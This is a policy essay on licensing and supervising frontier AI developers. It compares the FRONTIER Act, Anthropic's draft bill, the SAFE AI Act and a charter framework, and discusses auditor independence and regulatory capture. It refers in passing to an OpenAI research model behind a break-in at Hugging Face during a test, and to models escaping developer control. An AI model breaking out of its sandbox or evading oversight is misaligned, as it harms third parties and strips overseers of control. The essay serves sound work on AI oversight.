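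The revenue test, however, has a gap. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a LessWrong post on the June draft, pointed out that a rich company with nothing to sell could easily avoid the rules, and named Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. Under the July text, a company could still spend $3 billion on training, earn nothing and escape the main duties, even though outsiders can't see how a developer internally uses models it never releases.

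Even the rule against splitting has a gap. The July text defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is under its control, "through an intermediary". Read literally, that excludes a parent that owns its subsidiary directly. This is presumably a drafting error, and a court might well include direct owners anyway, but it's the sort of error that a developer's lawyers would find.

### When a company loses its license

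A government that revoked a large developer's license would also cut off the hospitals, banks and agencies that use its models. Everyone involved, including the developer, would know this, so a threat to revoke the license is less believable when the company is bigger.

Supervisors can solve part of this problem with smaller punishments. In 2018, after Wells Fargo's staff had opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing but let it stay open. The limit lasted seven years. A supervisor of AI developers could forbid a company from starting new training runs, or stop its employees from using a certain model, while existing customers kept their service.

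In June 2026, the US government made Anthropic suspend two models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). This showed that the government would interrupt a leading developer's business, but permanently closing a company would be a much bigger step.

A company that loses its license to train models also still has the weights, and it may be losing money and laying off the people who guarded them. The law would have to specify whether the company must delete the weights, hand them to another licensed developer or keep them under guard. Deleting them is difficult because every copy has to be found. In July, OpenAI was trying to find all the saved copies from its research model's family and overlooked one for several days.

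A developer's loss of its license has no effect on copies of a model that someone else already has. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that covering the leading developers might not be enough once dangerous capabilities spread. They suggest that a second set of rules could cover the companies that trail the frontier if there were few enough of them, but they don't expect that to last, and write that "we do not have any very good answer".

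A spending trigger makes this problem worse over time. Suppose a dangerous capability costs $2 billion to develop this year and the cost halves every year. After three years, it costs $250 million, so a company could stay far below a $1 billion trigger and develop the capability without a license, even though it would be just as dangerous as before.

Lawmakers could lower the thresholds as costs fell. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, that would take another act of Congress, because the bill lets a new under secretary of commerce raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. Lower thresholds would also cover more companies, perhaps dozens, and supervisors would have less time for each.

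The Hugging Face break-in supports the view that regulation will still need to cover the leading companies, since the research model behind most of it never left OpenAI. Licensing is much better suited to preventing accidents inside those companies than to preventing misuse of capabilities that were new two years ago. Because open-weight models are only months behind, such misuse can follow soon after a capability first appears.

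### Four proposals for regulating developers

Lawmakers and one developer have proposed four schemes aimed mainly at companies, and only one of them would license those companies.

| | Does the developer need a license? | Main duties | Can the government block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Charter Act | Yes | Safety officer, sworn certifications, board seats for outsiders | Yes, high-risk systems need approval before release |
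| FRONTIER Act | No | Safety framework, audits, incident reports | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft | No | Tests, safety plans, outside evaluations, incident reports | Only in an emergency, and only through a judge |
| SAFE AI Act | No | Government evaluators on site, safety standards, possible limits on growth | Yes |

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, released the charter framework on 1 October 2026 but has not yet turned it into a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need one from a new federal authority. Charters would need reapproval every 10 years. Executives would certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury, an independent chief safety officer would report to the board, and federal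 inspectors could order a shutdown.

This is full licensing of the firm, plus approval of each high-risk system. It also answers the objection about smaller developers, because companies of any size would need a charter. The drawback is that the danger would no longer be concentrated in a few companies that supervisors could watch closely. Broadband Breakfast points out that the framework doesn't define "AI company", so it isn't clear whether an online shop with its own chatbot would need a charter.

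The framework's oddest requirement is that Congress approve the largest companies. Congress has not managed to pass a general law on frontier AI, and it would have to vote on individual developers, each with lobbyists and competitors. Much of the framework has little to do with catastrophic risk. It would give a union representative a seat on the board, force companies to choose between owning AI systems and owning the infrastructure they run on, and tax certain uses of data. Someone could support chartering AI companies and oppose most of these measures, or the reverse.

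The FRONTIER Act would license auditors rather than developers. Under the July text, a large developer would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally, how it protects the weights, and how it responds to incidents.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong post about the July bill, adds that developers would have to report critical incidents within 72 hours, join a public register and disclose their owners. Three of the four kinds of critical incident, including losing control of a model, require no actual harm. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have counted as a critical incident under the bill, but it was doubtful whether it did under California's SB 53.

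The July bill also included an emergency power for the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This puts a company in much the same position as one that can lose a license, except that the government must first find an emergency, whereas a licensed company must keep showing that it deserves to continue.

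Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since revised the bill, and her Republican co-author has not formally joined her. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported in November that she planned to leave stricter state laws in place, expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Hashim and colleagues say that the revised bill would let the government block dangerous models but would not set binding federal safety standards. They consider it the least prescriptive of the three serious bills in Congress, along with the SAFE AI Act and Schiff's MONITOR Act.

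Anthropic's draft, which it shared privately with members of Congress in October, would be harder to use against a developer. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) traces the draft to a framework Anthropic published in June. Under that framework, the rules would cover a developer of very large models if it had more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A developer with no revenue could therefore be covered because of its spending alone.

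Under the draft, the Commerce Department would be the only agency that could suspend a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that a catastrophe was foreseeable and imminent. The catastrophe would have to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and result from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

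Anthropic had lost its best models for weeks that summer, so it had an obvious interest in such a clause. Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the paper on covering companies, called the draft "astonishingly bad", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act but pretty reasonable, and he saw some sense in limiting emergency powers that a president could use against a company he disliked.

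Anthropic's public position has changed since the October draft, so the draft is probably a poor guide to what the company would now accept. Common Dreams reports that on 30 November Amodei called for government authority to block unsafe models, for independent evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies, and for safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models further. He also said Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

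### Supervising without a license

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to full supervision without a license. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft soon afterward. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties, an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

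Under the draft, according to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders, which would presumably have given Hugging Face a claim against OpenAI.

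Testing before internal use would close the gap that let the research model escape notice. It would help by putting people in the building who could see the warning signs and had no launch date to meet. It wouldn't remove the danger, because the break-in happened during a test. Government evaluators running the same exercise in the same sandbox could have had the same accident, and AISI, a government body, had its own accident two weeks later.

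The draft's most unusual power would let CAISI hold a company to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing its models. For example, CAISI could bar a developer from using more than twice the computing power of its previous largest training run until the developer had passed certain tests. A limit on computing power is fairly easy to check, but a limit on capability would be much harder to check because new scaffolding alone can raise a model's score, as it did for Astra.

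CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. An authority that approved models one at a time would have no comparable power over how quickly developers built the next one.

Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the emergency power would apply almost at once. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem. If open-weight models keep catching up at their recent rate, many capabilities that were new when the bill passed would be available in freely downloadable models before the evaluators started work.

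### Who checks the checkers

Examiners would spend most of their time comparing a company's written rules with its test logs, reading its incident reports and interviewing staff who had raised concerns. They would then tell managers privately what to fix and by when. If nothing changed, the examiners could publish their findings, fine the company or restrict its activities.

The main shortage is of qualified examiners. Placing thirty at each of five developers would take 150 people, not many for a federal agency. But Hatheway notes that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. The government would be hiring largely from the companies it would inspect, and competing with them on pay.

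Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, usually begins with daily contact and seldom involves bribes. An examiner who spends every day with a company's engineers hears their side of each question, may come to share their view of which risks are silly, and may hope to work there one day. With only five companies, an examiner who offends one loses access to a fifth of the best jobs. An agency can rotate examiners among companies and make them wait a year or two before joining one they inspected, but either rule makes it harder to recruit good people.

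Licensing can also benefit the companies that already have licenses. A rule that costs $50 million a year to follow is a nuisance to the largest developers but could put a new competitor out of business. Requiring a license only above a high level of spending reduces this problem, because a startup doesn't need one until it is large. Jayapal's charter lacks this protection because it would apply from the start.

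Using private auditors avoids some of the hiring problem but creates a conflict of interest. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims now rest on tests the companies run themselves or on assessors they choose, and proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. In MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Gottheimer argues that outside testers also lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

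The July text of the FRONTIER Act included several provisions to keep auditors honest. An auditor would have to prove its independence from the industry to get a license. It could lose the license if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This would give auditors a reason to report problems. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether auditors were still independent.

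The bill would also require every large developer to have a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. Only the very large ones, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a licensed auditor to judge whether the framework and the precautions are good enough. That is far harder than checking compliance, because the test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest auditors could easily disagree about the risk by a factor of ten.

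Anthropic's draft would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't require them to hold a government license. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. In posts that Mowshowitz collected, Bullock predicts a race to the bottom, in which auditors compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. He has a point, because even if this year's payment doesn't depend on the result, an auditor's future income can depend on whether the developer hires it again. But Bullock credits the draft with employing auditors continuously and giving them better access to information than the FRONTIER Act would.

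Government evaluators, such as those in the SAFE AI Act, don't need to win customers, but they answer to the president's appointees. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, says the Trump administration already regularly prevents frontier releases on criteria it hasn't specified. An administration that could also revoke licenses would have even more power over companies it disliked. Published standards and a quick appeal to a court would limit the abuse, but they would also slow the government's response when a model is dangerous.

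### The White House accord and its auditors

While Congress considered these bills, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord addresses the company's conduct, as the organization view would recommend, but it creates no license that could be revoked, and no court can enforce the promises.

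Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. If the deadline rests only on the accord, a company could miss it without breaking any law. It might still hesitate to do so, because in June the Commerce Department used a power that Congress had created for a different purpose to stop Anthropic's best models.

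Hiring an auditor by the deadline is also much easier than completing an audit. If Brundage and colleagues' estimates are right, an auditor who starts in January 2027 could learn within months whether a developer follows its own procedures but would need several years to learn whether its managers hide bad news.
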